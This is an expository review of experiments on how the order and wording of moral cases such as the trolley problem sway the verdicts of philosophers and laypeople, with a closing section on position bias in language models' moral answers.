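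| Decoy | An extra option that makes another look better | Weak | Weak |

Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Horvath and Wiegmann think ethicists have a real advantage in some cases, especially Focus. In the discussion below the post, Schwitzgebel asked whether the smaller effects among ethicists in Focus and Prospect would survive a correction for testing several scenarios. Wiegmann answered that only the Prospect result would, although he would bet on the Focus result replicating.

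The advantage in Prospect is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, in which wording affected philosophers' answers to similar problems at least as much as other academics'. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance, the materials or the participants explained the discrepancy. The comparison groups may also matter. If people with advanced degrees in any subject are somewhat less sensitive to wording, ethicists would show a larger advantage over laypeople than over other academics, even if philosophical training had no effect.

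A commenter suggested that "killed" makes readers think of an intention to kill, which could be morally relevant. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead. Laypeople who read it that way would be misinterpreting the case, so the ethicists would still have an advantage, though perhaps only in reading comprehension.

Horvath and Wiegmann call the result "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because philosophers can't tell in advance which biases they will resist. At best, experiments could support a separate defence for each bias. This is a fair assessment, and it leaves a much weaker defence than Ludwig suggested when he compared philosophers with mathematicians.

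Two studies on related topics also give little support to the idea that philosophers are generally immune to bias. In the first, the philosopher Guido Löhr gave each participant several versions of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give someone a perfectly happy life of simulated experiences. Horvath reports that philosophers answered somewhat more consistently than laypeople, but 29% of them still gave inconsistent answers. The second, *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate. More extraverted people tend to judge free will and moral responsibility differently from less extraverted people, and expertise did not remove this link.

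### Rini's objection

Rini objects that the experiments by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich and by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) did not test whether philosophers have better intuitions, though she does not claim that they do.

She starts from the fact that the two groups had different tasks. A layperson who reads Switch for the first time has to form a verdict, whereas a philosopher has probably taught the case, may have published on it, and would naturally report the verdict they reached years ago. The order of two cases in a questionnaire can't influence a verdict they had already formed.

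We should therefore expect little or no effect in philosophers, even if the expertise defence is false. They might have been just as biased as anyone when they first met the cases, but that bias would already be part of their settled view. Yet the experiments did find effects. Rini argues that we should not accept such a surprising result until we can explain it, and she considers four explanations:

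- **Not experts:** some respondents exaggerated their qualifications or had never come across the cases.
- **Inattention:** some answered too quickly to recognise the cases.
- **No settled view:** some knew the cases but had never made up their minds, and the questionnaire forced them to choose.
- **Unstable views:** some had made up their minds before, but their verdicts change from one occasion to another.

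She thinks that only unstable views could threaten the expertise defence, because philosophers are supposed to build theories on what John Rawls called considered judgments, not on every passing reaction. People make considered judgments carefully, hold them with confidence and keep them over time. Hurried answers don't qualify, and neither does a forced choice by someone who would rather not choose. Many philosophers may prefer not to choose. In a survey of the profession that allowed other answers, only 47.9% simply accepted switching or not switching in the trolley case. The rest said they leaned one way, that there was no fact of the matter, or something else.

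Unstable views may be harmless if philosophers know they are unstable. Someone who is torn about the Doctrine of the Double Effect can avoid relying on it. Jennifer Cole Wright found that order affected laypeople's verdicts less when they were confident in them, which is some evidence that people can tell when they are torn. So Rini thinks the defence is threatened only if order changes the verdicts of philosophers who believe their views are stable.

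The difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of philosophers whom the manipulation affected. Rini treats it as the actual share and concludes that only a minority were susceptible. Most philosophers may have had stable verdicts, but the results don't establish that. Her argument doesn't require the susceptible group to be a minority, since she could offer the same explanations for a larger group.

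### How far the 2015 experiment answers her

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected some of the information that Rini had found missing. They found no sign that order mattered less to philosophers who knew the cases, had been told to reflect or already held a stable opinion. It should have mattered less to these philosophers if unfamiliarity, haste or the lack of a settled view had caused the earlier effects.

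The answers about stable opinions matter most because they identify philosophers who would not admit to being torn, the group whose verdicts Rini said would have to shift. But the experiment could have missed even a considerable advantage for these philosophers, so it casts doubt on Rini's more comforting explanations without ruling them out.

The answer format is another limitation. A philosopher may have believed for twenty years that flipping the switch is permissible without ever having rated it on a seven-point scale, and would then have to make up a number on the spot. This would explain how order can affect ratings of very familiar cases. It would also mean that a philosopher's rating can shift from 3 to 4 while their view about what is permissible stays the same.

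The gap doesn't explain everything. Someone with a settled view that Push is worse than Switch should rate Push worse in either order, whatever the exact numbers, yet order changed how often philosophers gave the two cases the same score. The disease problem asks for a choice between two programmes, so nobody has to invent a number. But most people who have heard of that problem know it as an example of bias, and may never have decided which programme is better.

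Rini's objection applies differently to the actor-observer experiments because they asked yes-or-no questions about famous cases, so philosophers should have found it easy to report a verdict they had already reached. She was right to find the results surprising, but if the later failures to replicate them are correct, the reported effect does not exist.

New cases would reduce the problem of familiarity, but Rini doubts that they would eliminate it, because a test of moral expertise has to use distinctions that matter in moral philosophy, and philosophers will recognise those distinctions in a new story. She recommends testing the same philosophers at two different times, letting them answer "not sure", and recording how confident they are and whether they think their views are stable. To separate order effects from ordinary changes of mind, such a study would also need some participants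 who see the cases in the same order both times.

### What students learn

A more recent study did follow people over time, but the participants were students. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel tracked philosophy undergraduates at the University of Warsaw for three and a half years and compared them with cognitive science students. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* describes the results.

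The philosophy students' verdicts on two well-known moral cases changed during and after the year in which they took ethics, but their verdicts on Nozick's experience machine did not. The researchers found no persuasive evidence that learning about some cases affected judgments about others, as we would expect if philosophy taught a general skill that students could apply to cases they had never discussed in class. The researchers think the students mostly adopted the standard verdicts their teachers had presented.

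The study did not test order or framing effects, and some of the comparison students had also taken philosophy courses. Professional philosophers might also have skills that take longer than an undergraduate degree to develop. Even so, the result undermines one argument for the expertise defence. That argument says philosophers must be better judges of cases because their verdicts differ from other people's, but students can learn the accepted answer without becoming harder to mislead.

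### Might the expertise lie in argument?

Philosophers spend much more time making and criticising arguments than reporting their first reactions. Rini therefore distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher might have the same biased first reaction as anyone else, but notice that it conflicts with other judgments and discard it.

Horvath, who argued for the expertise defence in 2010, now regards special expertise in intuition as "largely a myth" and argument as the profession's core skill. He draws on Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, who examined famous thought experiments and found that their authors gave reasons for their verdicts. Edmund Gettier, for example, described a man whose well-supported belief is true by coincidence, and gave the coincidence as the reason the man lacks knowledge. If philosophers generally work this way, experiments on verdicts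 given without argument test the wrong thing.

This reply is weaker in ethics than it may be elsewhere. Horvath himself names Frances Kamm, a leading moral philosopher, as someone who openly relies on intuitions about cases. Philosophers may also accept the premises of their arguments, such as that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, because of how they judge cases. Horvath answers that experimenters have hardly tested intuitions about general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did test one such principle, the Doctrine of the Double Effect. The order in which philosophers saw the cases affected their answers about it in the 2012 study but not in the 2015 study.

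The lack of feedback may be a problem for arguments too. Bach (2019) points out that if it prevents philosophers from developing expert intuitions, it should also hinder their other work, such as building theories. Philosophers do get some feedback on arguments, since colleagues can show that a conclusion doesn't follow or that two claims contradict each other. But it is much harder to show that a moral premise is false.

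Direct evidence that philosophers reason better than laypeople is limited. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite 1993 work by the psychologist James Rest, who found that people with graduate training in philosophy gave more sophisticated responses to moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. But a sophisticated answer may still defend the first verdict that came to mind. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish experts who are immune to bias from experts who are informed. According to Horvath, their study, which used cases from theoretical philosophy rather than ethics, found that philosophers differed from laypeople in skills such as judging which features of a case are relevant, although the overall pattern of answers was fairly similar. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* argues against the idea that philosophers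 have reasoning skills that work in every domain, so success with one kind of argument may not carry over to another.

Tasks with checkable answers would give better evidence. Researchers could hide the same logical mistake in several moral arguments, some with conclusions a philosopher accepts and some with conclusions they reject, and see whether the philosopher finds it equally often in both. Or they could ask philosophers and other academics to write arguments about unfamiliar cases, and have judges who don't know who wrote them check whether the conclusions follow and whether the arguments answer obvious objections.

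Neither task would show whether skill in argument corrects for order effects. To test this, researchers could randomly assign philosophers to read two new cases in one order or the other and record their first verdicts. The philosophers would then write and defend an argument about both cases before giving a final verdict. If the two groups' final verdicts were much closer than their first ones, argument would have removed part of the order effect. If the groups remained just as far apart but gave better reasons, their skill would mainly have helped them defend their initial verdicts.

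## Why does the order of cases change a moral verdict?

In the trolley cases, people approve of flipping the switch much less if they have just read Push, but their verdict on pushing changes little if they have just read Switch. A simple wish to repeat one's last answer would explain the first result but not the second.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, measured the pattern in experiments with online participants in Britain. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). In most of the cases, the train threatened three people instead of the usual five. The researchers also invented a case called PosPush, in which a bystander can save the three by pushing them off the track. The train then kills one person further along, whom their bodies would have shielded. PosPush involves physical pushing and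 one death, as Push does, but most people approve of it.

| Case rated | Other case in the pair | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Switch, 1,000 lives at stake | Push, 1,000 lives | 4.94 | 3.66 |
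| Push, 1,000 lives at stake | Switch, 1,000 lives | 3.08 | 3.37 |

Approval of Switch fell sharply after Push and rose slightly after PosPush, although the rise was significant only on a one-sided test. Approval of Push and PosPush did not change significantly.

But judgments of Push can shift. In their larger 2015 sample, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people judged both Push and Drop somewhat less bad after Switch. The shift in Push was so small (d = 0.18) that the sample of 172 people in the table's first pair of rows had only about a one-in-five chance of revealing it.

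### Consistency with the last answer

Petrinovich and O'Neill thought that how strongly people first agreed or disagreed carried over to their later answers. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save several may feel pressure to refuse again in another case with the same numbers.

This pressure should be greater when the cases are more alike, which fits the results of an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues. Fifty people in Göttingen judged five cases in a row, either from Push to Switch or from Switch to Push, with three intermediate cases to keep each step small. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, again on a six-point scale. About two-thirds of participants approved of flipping the switch when Switch came first, and about two-thirds disapproved when it came last. The shift was unusually large, perhaps because each case was so similar to the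 previous one that people saw no reason to change their answer, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it had no comparison group that skipped the intermediate cases.

But the pressure worked in only one direction. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 17 people who first approved of Switch, 11 then disapproved of Push. Of the 20 who first disapproved of Push, only three then approved of Switch.

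In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman proposed that people want to be consistent but have a stronger intuition about Push than about Switch, because emotion supports it, so when the two verdicts conflict, they revise the weaker one. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a version of this idea by raising the number of people at risk to 1,000. This brought the average rating of Push close to the midpoint of the scale (3.5) and moved Switch further from it. If people adjust the less extreme verdict to fit the more extreme one, seeing Switch first should now have changed ratings of Push. Instead, ratings of Switch still fell by 1.3 points when it came after Push, and ratings of Push did not change significantly.

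Wiegmann and Waldmann regard this as a refutation, which seems too strong. They inferred confidence from the ratings instead of asking about it. An average near the midpoint can occur because people are unsure, or because some are sure that pushing is right and others are sure that it is wrong.

Another reason for the asymmetry, Wiegmann and colleagues suggested, is that prohibitions call for a justification and permissions usually don't. Parents think of a reason when they forbid a child to play with knives, but not when they let the child breathe. Similarly, someone who condemns pushing may settle on a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to Switch. Someone who approves of flipping the switch doesn't need a principle, so they have none to apply to Push.

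Push didn't lower ratings of PosPush, though on this account we might expect it to, since an innocent person dies in both cases. However, when Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to place the cases on a scale from "killing" to "saving", most put PosPush towards the "saving" end, so they may not have thought that a principle against killing applied to it.

### Emotion carried over from Push

Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that cases like Push are more likely than cases like Switch to activate brain regions associated with emotion. In Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional reactions lead people to condemn the killing, and more deliberate reasoning leads them to weigh the lives lost against the lives saved. If Push came first, revulsion at it could linger and affect the verdict on Switch. If Switch came first, people would start by counting lives, but Push would still revolt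 them.

If revulsion at Push spreads to the next case, Push should also make PosPush seem worse, but it has no detectable effect. One could reply that revulsion spreads only to neutral cases, and that PosPush arouses positive feelings that block it. Wiegmann and Waldmann object that this reply is ad hoc. They also cite two studies that found no difference in emotional involvement between Switch and Push. If those studies are right, Push doesn't arouse extra emotion that could spread to the next case.

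Another way to test the emotional account is to make the cases less upsetting. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, first replaced Push with a remotely operated trapdoor, as in Drop. Ratings of the trapdoor case and Switch differed more when Switch came first (d = 0.52) than when the trapdoor did (d = 0.24). But neither case's rating changed significantly with order, so this is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data are stronger evidence, because Drop affected how often people rated the two cases equally about as much as Push did. Still, dropping someone in front of a train may be upsetting enough for the emotional account to apply.

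In another experiment, Mihailov and colleagues asked 311 people whether someone should sacrifice one teacup to save five. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five teacups, and the person can divert it with a lever so that it breaks only one. In the other, a toy truck threatens the cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw a teacup at it.

People approved less of diverting the train when they had just read about throwing a cup (d = 0.45), and more of throwing a cup when they had just read about diverting the train (d = 0.27). So order effects can occur with little or no emotion.

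This doesn't rule out a role for emotion in the original asymmetry. The two-way shift, which Mihailov and colleagues call a puzzle, is roughly what Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 proposal would predict. The wish to be consistent can change both verdicts when people have no strong feelings about either case, but when one case involves pushing a man to his death, that verdict stays the same and the other changes.

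A further result is hard to fit into any of these accounts. The researchers asked another 333 people whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking teacups. People thought that throwing a cup broke the rule more clearly than diverting the train did, but the order of the cases made no detectable difference. Order did have an effect when the victims were people and the rule was not to kill, so judgments about rules are not immune to it. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that how a harm comes about matters less to people when the victim is an object without rights.

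### Attention to a different part of the causal structure

Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing. Most people see four prongs, but if they have just looked at a similar, unambiguous drawing with three prongs, they see three.

They think Switch is ambiguous because the rescue and the death lie on separate causal paths. If the diverted train broke down before it reached the one person, the three would still survive. A reader can therefore think about either path without the other. In Push, the man's death is a step in the rescue. A reader can think about how the push kills him without thinking about the rescue, but can't think about how it saves anyone without thinking about his death.

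By default, according to the theory, people who read Switch attend to the saving, and people who read Push attend to the killing. After Push, readers look for the same path from action to death in Switch, find it, and judge Switch more harshly. After Switch, they look for a direct path from action to rescue in Push, but there isn't one. The first case therefore changes the second verdict only if two conditions hold:

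- the second case has a path that matches the one the reader attended to in the first;
- people would normally judge the two cases differently.

The theory correctly predicts several of the results in the table. PosPush raises ratings of Switch because it draws attention to the people being saved. Push and PosPush don't affect each other's ratings, even though people judge them very differently, because each highlights a path that the other lacks.

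The pattern also appeared in stories about a house fire, a shark attack and a hospital gas leak. In one shark story, a bystander makes a noise that diverts the shark towards another swimmer. In the companion story, he shoots someone on a pier so that the victim falls into the water and the shark eats that person instead. Across the three settings, ratings of the cases with separate paths fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came second, while ratings of the cases that used a victim as a means hardly changed (2.60 and 2.69). A story from one setting could affect ratings of a story from another, so the effect did not depend on trains.

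In Wiegmann and Waldmann's most direct test, participants rated each act on the scale from "killing" (1) to "saving" (6). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push stayed at about 2.5 in both orders. This fits the theory, but the causation could run the other way. Knobe's experiments suggest that people sometimes condemn an act first and then describe it to match, so participants may have rated Switch closer to "killing" because Push had already made them disapprove of Switch.

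Drop involves using the victim's body to stop the boxcar, so according to the theory, reading Switch first should not have made it seem less bad. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, it did (d = 0.31). Throwing a teacup also became more acceptable after the case with the lever, which is a problem for the theory for the same reason. The theory explains well why judgments about Switch are easy to influence, but its stronger claim, that cases like Switch can't influence judgments about cases like Push, is probably false.

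### Revision of a general belief

People may also change their minds about a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that when lives are at stake, people should "take whatever means necessary" to save as many as they can. Most people agree with it, yet nearly everyone thinks a surgeon should not kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients (the Transplant case). Horne and colleagues expected people to notice the conflict and agree less strongly with the principle.

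Participants judged six short stories. The last was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Both groups then rated several statements, including the principle, on a slider without numbers, so that their answers would be hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, they judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

The Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group, both immediately (d = 0.79) and six hours later (d = 0.59). In a second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay, and Transplant still lowered their agreement. A lingering feeling of revulsion is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts six hours. Only about a third of participants returned for the later session, but their initial ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who dropped out.

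Belief revision could explain the asymmetry between Push and Switch. Push conflicts with a principle that most people accept, so reading it weakens their belief in the principle and their support for flipping the switch. Switch is consistent with the principle, so people who read it first have little to revise. In an earlier study, Horne, Powell and Spino found that reading Push also lowered people's agreement with the principle.

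Horne and colleagues did not ask the Transplant group about Switch, but there is other evidence that cases like Transplant affect judgments about Switch. Petrinovich and O'Neill's participants agreed less with diverting the trolley after two medical cases of this kind, and the philosopher Alistair Norcross has noticed the same effect in class when he presents Transplant before Switch.

If Push weakened people's belief in saving the most lives, it should have lowered their approval of PosPush, which saves just as many, but it didn't. Also, the ratings of the principle may reflect a change in how people understood it rather than in how strongly they believed it. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may not think of killing when they first read "whatever means necessary". Transplant would bring killing to mind, and those readers might then reject a statement they had never accepted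 in that sense.

The evidence doesn't show which of these processes is responsible, and more than one may be. Attention to causal paths explains the widest range of results with human victims, but explaining the shifts in Drop and the teacup cases also requires something like a wish for consistency.

### Could the shift be rational?

If people can learn something about a principle from one case, it may be reasonable for them to judge the next case differently. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how this could work.

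Suppose Anna is 50% confident in the principle that one should always do what saves the most lives. She treats her reactions to cases as fallible evidence about it:

- Pushing the man seems wrong to her. She thinks this reaction had a 20% chance of occurring if the principle is true and an 80% chance if it is false.
- Flipping the switch seems right to her. She thinks this reaction had a 90% chance of occurring if the principle is true and a 60% chance if it is false.

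To update on each case, Anna multiplies the odds that the principle is true by the ratio of the two chances. Her odds start at 1. Push multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and Switch multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 3/2. After both cases, her odds are 1 × 1/4 × 3/2 = 3/8, a probability of about 27%.

| Order | Confidence after the first case | Confidence after both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, then Push | 60% | 27% |
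| Push, then Switch | 20% | 27% |

If Anna rates each case as soon as she has read it, her ratings will depend on the order. When she rates Switch, her confidence in the principle is 60% if Switch comes first and 27% if it comes second. When she rates Push, her confidence is 20% if Push comes first and 27% if it comes second. So her approval of Switch should be a good deal lower after Push, and her approval of Push should be slightly higher after Switch. The experiments found this asymmetry, which arises because her reaction to Push is the stronger evidence. The asymmetry would also make her more likely to give the two cases similar scores when Push comes first.

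A difference between first and second position therefore does not by itself show that someone is irrational. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the usual argument against intuitions relies on an ambiguous principle. On one reading, there is good evidence that intuitions violate the principle, but the principle is false. On the other, the evidence is weak. Anna's example suggests how the two readings might differ. The principle that a verdict should never change after someone reads another case is false, but it is much more plausible that two people who start with the same beliefs and get the same evidence should end up with the same view.

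Anna's final confidence is 27% in both orders, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. If she could go back and rate Switch again after reading both cases, her rating should no longer depend on the order. Most of the experiments can't test this, because they record each answer before the next case appears. Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately stopped participants from changing earlier ratings.

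Questions asked after both cases are a better test of whether order effects are rational, because rational updating should not produce an order effect there. In 2012, philosophers' support for the Doctrine of the Double Effect, measured at the end of the questionnaire, still depended on the order of the cases. This is the strongest evidence against a rational explanation, but it failed to replicate in 2015.

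The rational explanation also has trouble accounting for philosophers' judgments. Someone who has taught Push and Switch for years already has the evidence from both cases, so reading Push again should teach them nothing. Yet ethics specialists showed a clear order effect in 2015. It is hard to believe that either case reminded them of a consideration they had forgotten, because Push and Switch are the two most famous examples in the field.

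The example also assumes that flipping the switch seems equally right to Anna in both orders. If reading Push makes flipping the switch seem wrong, she has different evidence and may reach a different final view, even if she makes no arithmetic mistakes. Emotion carried over from Push would distort her evidence this way, and a shift of attention could too. Whether order effects are rational therefore depends partly on which psychological explanation is correct.

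### The "at least" reading of the disease problem

Mandel's suggestion that readers take the numbers in the disease problem as minimums is also a defence of people's rationality, but it concerns an effect of wording. With the "saved" wording, between 200 and 600 people would then survive under the certain programme, so it is at least as good as the risky one, which saves 200 on average. With the "die" wording, at most 200 would survive under the certain programme, so the risky one is at least as good. Someone who switches programmes when the wording changes would be making the better choice both times.

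Schwitzgebel and Cushman object that the same sentences had much less effect in the second problem than in the first. The odds of choosing the risky programme were about a third as high when the "die" wording came second as when it came first, and a little more than twice as high when the "saved" wording came second. These figures are the squares of the reported odds ratios, to allow for the +1 and −1 coding. The changes removed most of the gap between the wordings.

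But if people who have seen both wordings realise that the numbers are exact, neither programme looks better on average, so their choices should move towards an even split. That is roughly what happened, so the second problem doesn't clearly favour either side.

The "at least" reading may explain part of the effect among people new to the problem, but it is unlikely to explain why the wording also influenced experts on framing effects, who presumably knew the numbers were exact.

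## Do language models' moral verdicts change with order?

The order of the options in a question changes many language models' moral verdicts, especially when a model has no strong preference between them. The experiments on philosophers instead varied the order of the cases. To repeat them with a model, researchers would have to present Switch and Push in the same conversation and vary which comes first. No published study appears to have done this.

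The two kinds of effect need different explanations. If a model's verdict on Switch changes when the question ends with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", the model must be responding to the position or label of an answer, not to an earlier case. This is position bias. In a conversation that starts with Push, the verdict on Switch can also depend on the story about Push and the model's own reply to it, because both are part of the text the model is continuing. The model's situation is then much closer to that of a philosopher who has just rated Push.

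### Reversing the options

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups. The language model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2".

They first found a flaw in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had used such dilemmas to infer what models value. His program distributed the options unevenly. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in about 75% of the dilemmas where the groups differed in size, and saved the pets in about 75% of those between people and pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to care about saving more lives and to value pets above people.

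After correcting this, Oh and Demberg gave four models 50,000 dilemmas in several formats and counted how often the choice changed:

| Model | Labels swapped | Scenarios swapped | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

Swapping the labels put "Case 2" first but left the scenarios in their original order. When the scenarios were swapped instead, "Case 1" still came first but described the other outcome.

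Random guessing would change the choice about half the time, so Mistral's 78% must reflect a systematic bias. Oh and Demberg attribute it to a preference for a particular label, but a preference for a place in the list fits better. If the model had favoured the label "Case 1", swapping the labels should also have changed most of its choices, but swapping them changed only 10%.

The paper doesn't report how often the models' choices would change if the same prompt were repeated, although the models picked their words partly at random. Separating the parts of the prompt with a pair of vertical bars, a trivial change, altered 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, so chance alone would probably alter no more than roughly that share. Swapping the scenarios altered 19%, so order probably accounts for at least eight percentage points. Models outside this test also chose one answer much more often than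 the other. Two versions of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33%.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That conclusion goes further than the data support. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether to save three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers, have no obvious answer, and someone with no view might also pick whichever option came first. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent where it had a clearer preference, which was for saving more lives and for saving people over pets. The models usually chose correctly when one option killed nobody, so they could follow the instructions.

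#### The trolley cases

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested position bias on the trolley cases. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem", asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no. The prompt for Push was similar. Himmelreich sent each version to four OpenAI models 100 times, and also reversed the order of the answer options to "No or Yes". The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to killing one person to save five.

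| Model | Switch, "Yes or No" | Switch, "No or Yes" | Push, "Yes or No" | Push, "No or Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 6% |

These shifts are small. The largest is in GPT-4o mini's answers about Switch. It is hard to interpret as a change of moral view, because the model answered "yes" even when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped.

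Order had a larger effect on whether the models answered. With "No or Yes", o3's refusals to answer about Push fell from 55% to 28%, and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%. In o3-mini, refusals fell from 86% to 52% and "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. A researcher who counted only clear answers would have missed most of this effect.

Rewording the question changed the models' verdicts much more than changing the order did. When the prompt described the case instead of naming it, GPT-4o's approval of flipping the switch rose from 14% to 100%, and o3-mini's approval of pushing rose from 2% to 71%.

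Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's verdicts changed between sessions. The model approved of flipping the switch in 30% of 1,000 replies on 5 March 2026, but in only 14% of 100 replies to the identical prompt nine days later, although its version number had not changed. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other surrounding software. Repeating a question within one session would not reveal this drift, and an experimenter who tested one order in the first session and the other in the second could easily have mistaken it for an order effect.

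#### Which person comes first

In Vitali and Banaji (2026), *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, whether a man or a woman came first in a scenario affected two models' ratings but had no detectable effect on people's. In one scenario, a man and a woman have both put out a fire, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely than the woman to be a firefighter. Other versions used tasks typical of butchers and construction workers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Each model gave 210 sets of ratings per trade, and the human ratings came from 604 participants in a 2019 study.

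The reported statistics imply that, in a typical trade, order shifted the average rating by about two-thirds of a point for Claude and nearly a full point for GPT-4o. For people, the shift was about 0.2 points, roughly what chance alone would produce. Most of each model's shift came from a single trade, firefighters for Claude and construction workers for GPT-4o, because ratings in the other trades varied too little to allow a large shift. These were also the only trades in which the model's replies were split. Claude agreed that the man was more likely to be a firefighter in 61% of its replies, and GPT-4o agreed about the construction worker in 44%, but each model hardly ever agreed with the equivalent claim about the other trades.

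The contrast with people was absent in a version of the study about doctors, where order had no detectable effect on people or on either model. Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 99.5% of its replies, which left almost no room for an effect.

#### Ranking moral values

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked models which of two wrongs was worse and presented every pair in both orders. Each wrong was described in one sentence and violated one of seven values, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Seven values make 21 pairs, and they used six sets of 21, from severe wrongs to mild ones.

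The measurement used the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" before it picked an answer. These probabilities are the same each time the prompt is repeated, so any difference between the two orders comes from the order itself.

If a model's 21 choices reflect a ranking of the values, a model that rates A worse than B, and B worse than C, should also rate A worse than C. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on six sets each. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed where the choices were inconsistent with one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

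The figure of 26 out of 30 makes the models look less stable than they were, because one changed choice among the 21 is enough to alter a ranking, even if the model's probability moved only from 51% to 49%. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of changing, about 87% of the sets would be affected, as the researchers found. The typical rate at which choices changed could therefore have been well below the rates for the older models in Oh and Demberg's study. GPT-5.2, the most stable model, gave the same ranking in both orders for three of its six sets.

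### How position bias arises, and what averaging removes

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is from all the text it has received, so the labels and order of the options can affect its answer, as well as their content. If a certain label or position was more often the right answer in the texts a model was trained on, the model may come to favour it. Most language models also process text from left to right, so the first option can affect how they process the second, but not the reverse. The experiments above measured only answers and probabilities, so they don't establish how much either cause contributes.

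*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an extreme order effect in GPT-3.5. When asked for its political orientation about a thousand times with "strongly conservative" listed last, the model chose that answer 99.6% of the time. When "strongly liberal" was last, it chose that answer 99.3% of the time. Reversing the order of the answers also overturned one of two moral verdicts about praise and blame.

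Usually the content matters too, and the bias only tips the balance. Suppose a model would choose to divert the boxcar with odds of 1.5 to 1 if it had no position bias, and that coming first multiplies an option's odds by 3:

| Place of "divert the boxcar" | Odds of choosing it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 82% |
| Second | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Average of the two | | 58% |

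The average is close to the 60% that the model would give without the bias. If the model's preference were much stronger, at odds of 30 to 1, the probabilities in the two orders would be 99% and 91%, so the verdict would rarely change. In the experiments, too, order mattered most where the model was divided.

Researchers often remove position bias from their totals by using every order equally often. For example, *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model could answer that someone should do something, that they shouldn't, or that it couldn't decide. The researchers ran each of the six possible orders of these answers five times.

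But someone who asks a chatbot for advice normally asks once, in one order. In the example above, the chance that the model recommends the diversion to that person is either 82% or 33%, depending on the order, rather than the 58% average. The average can also hide the bias completely. A model that always chose the first option would score 50% overall, just like one whose answers were evenly split because of the content. To correct a single piece of advice, the software would have to put the question to the model in both orders and combine the answers, or tell the user when they conflict.

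Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can create a pattern that was absent from the separate results. When they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking of the seven values, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of the four, the averaged ranking did not match any of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging over severity, as well as over order, could have contributed to the mismatch.

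### Several questions in one conversation

A model's moral choices can look very different when it makes a series of them rather than just one. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which people could keep money or spend it to reduce the electric shocks another person received. Eleven models made a single choice in two versions of the experiment and a series of choices in three others.

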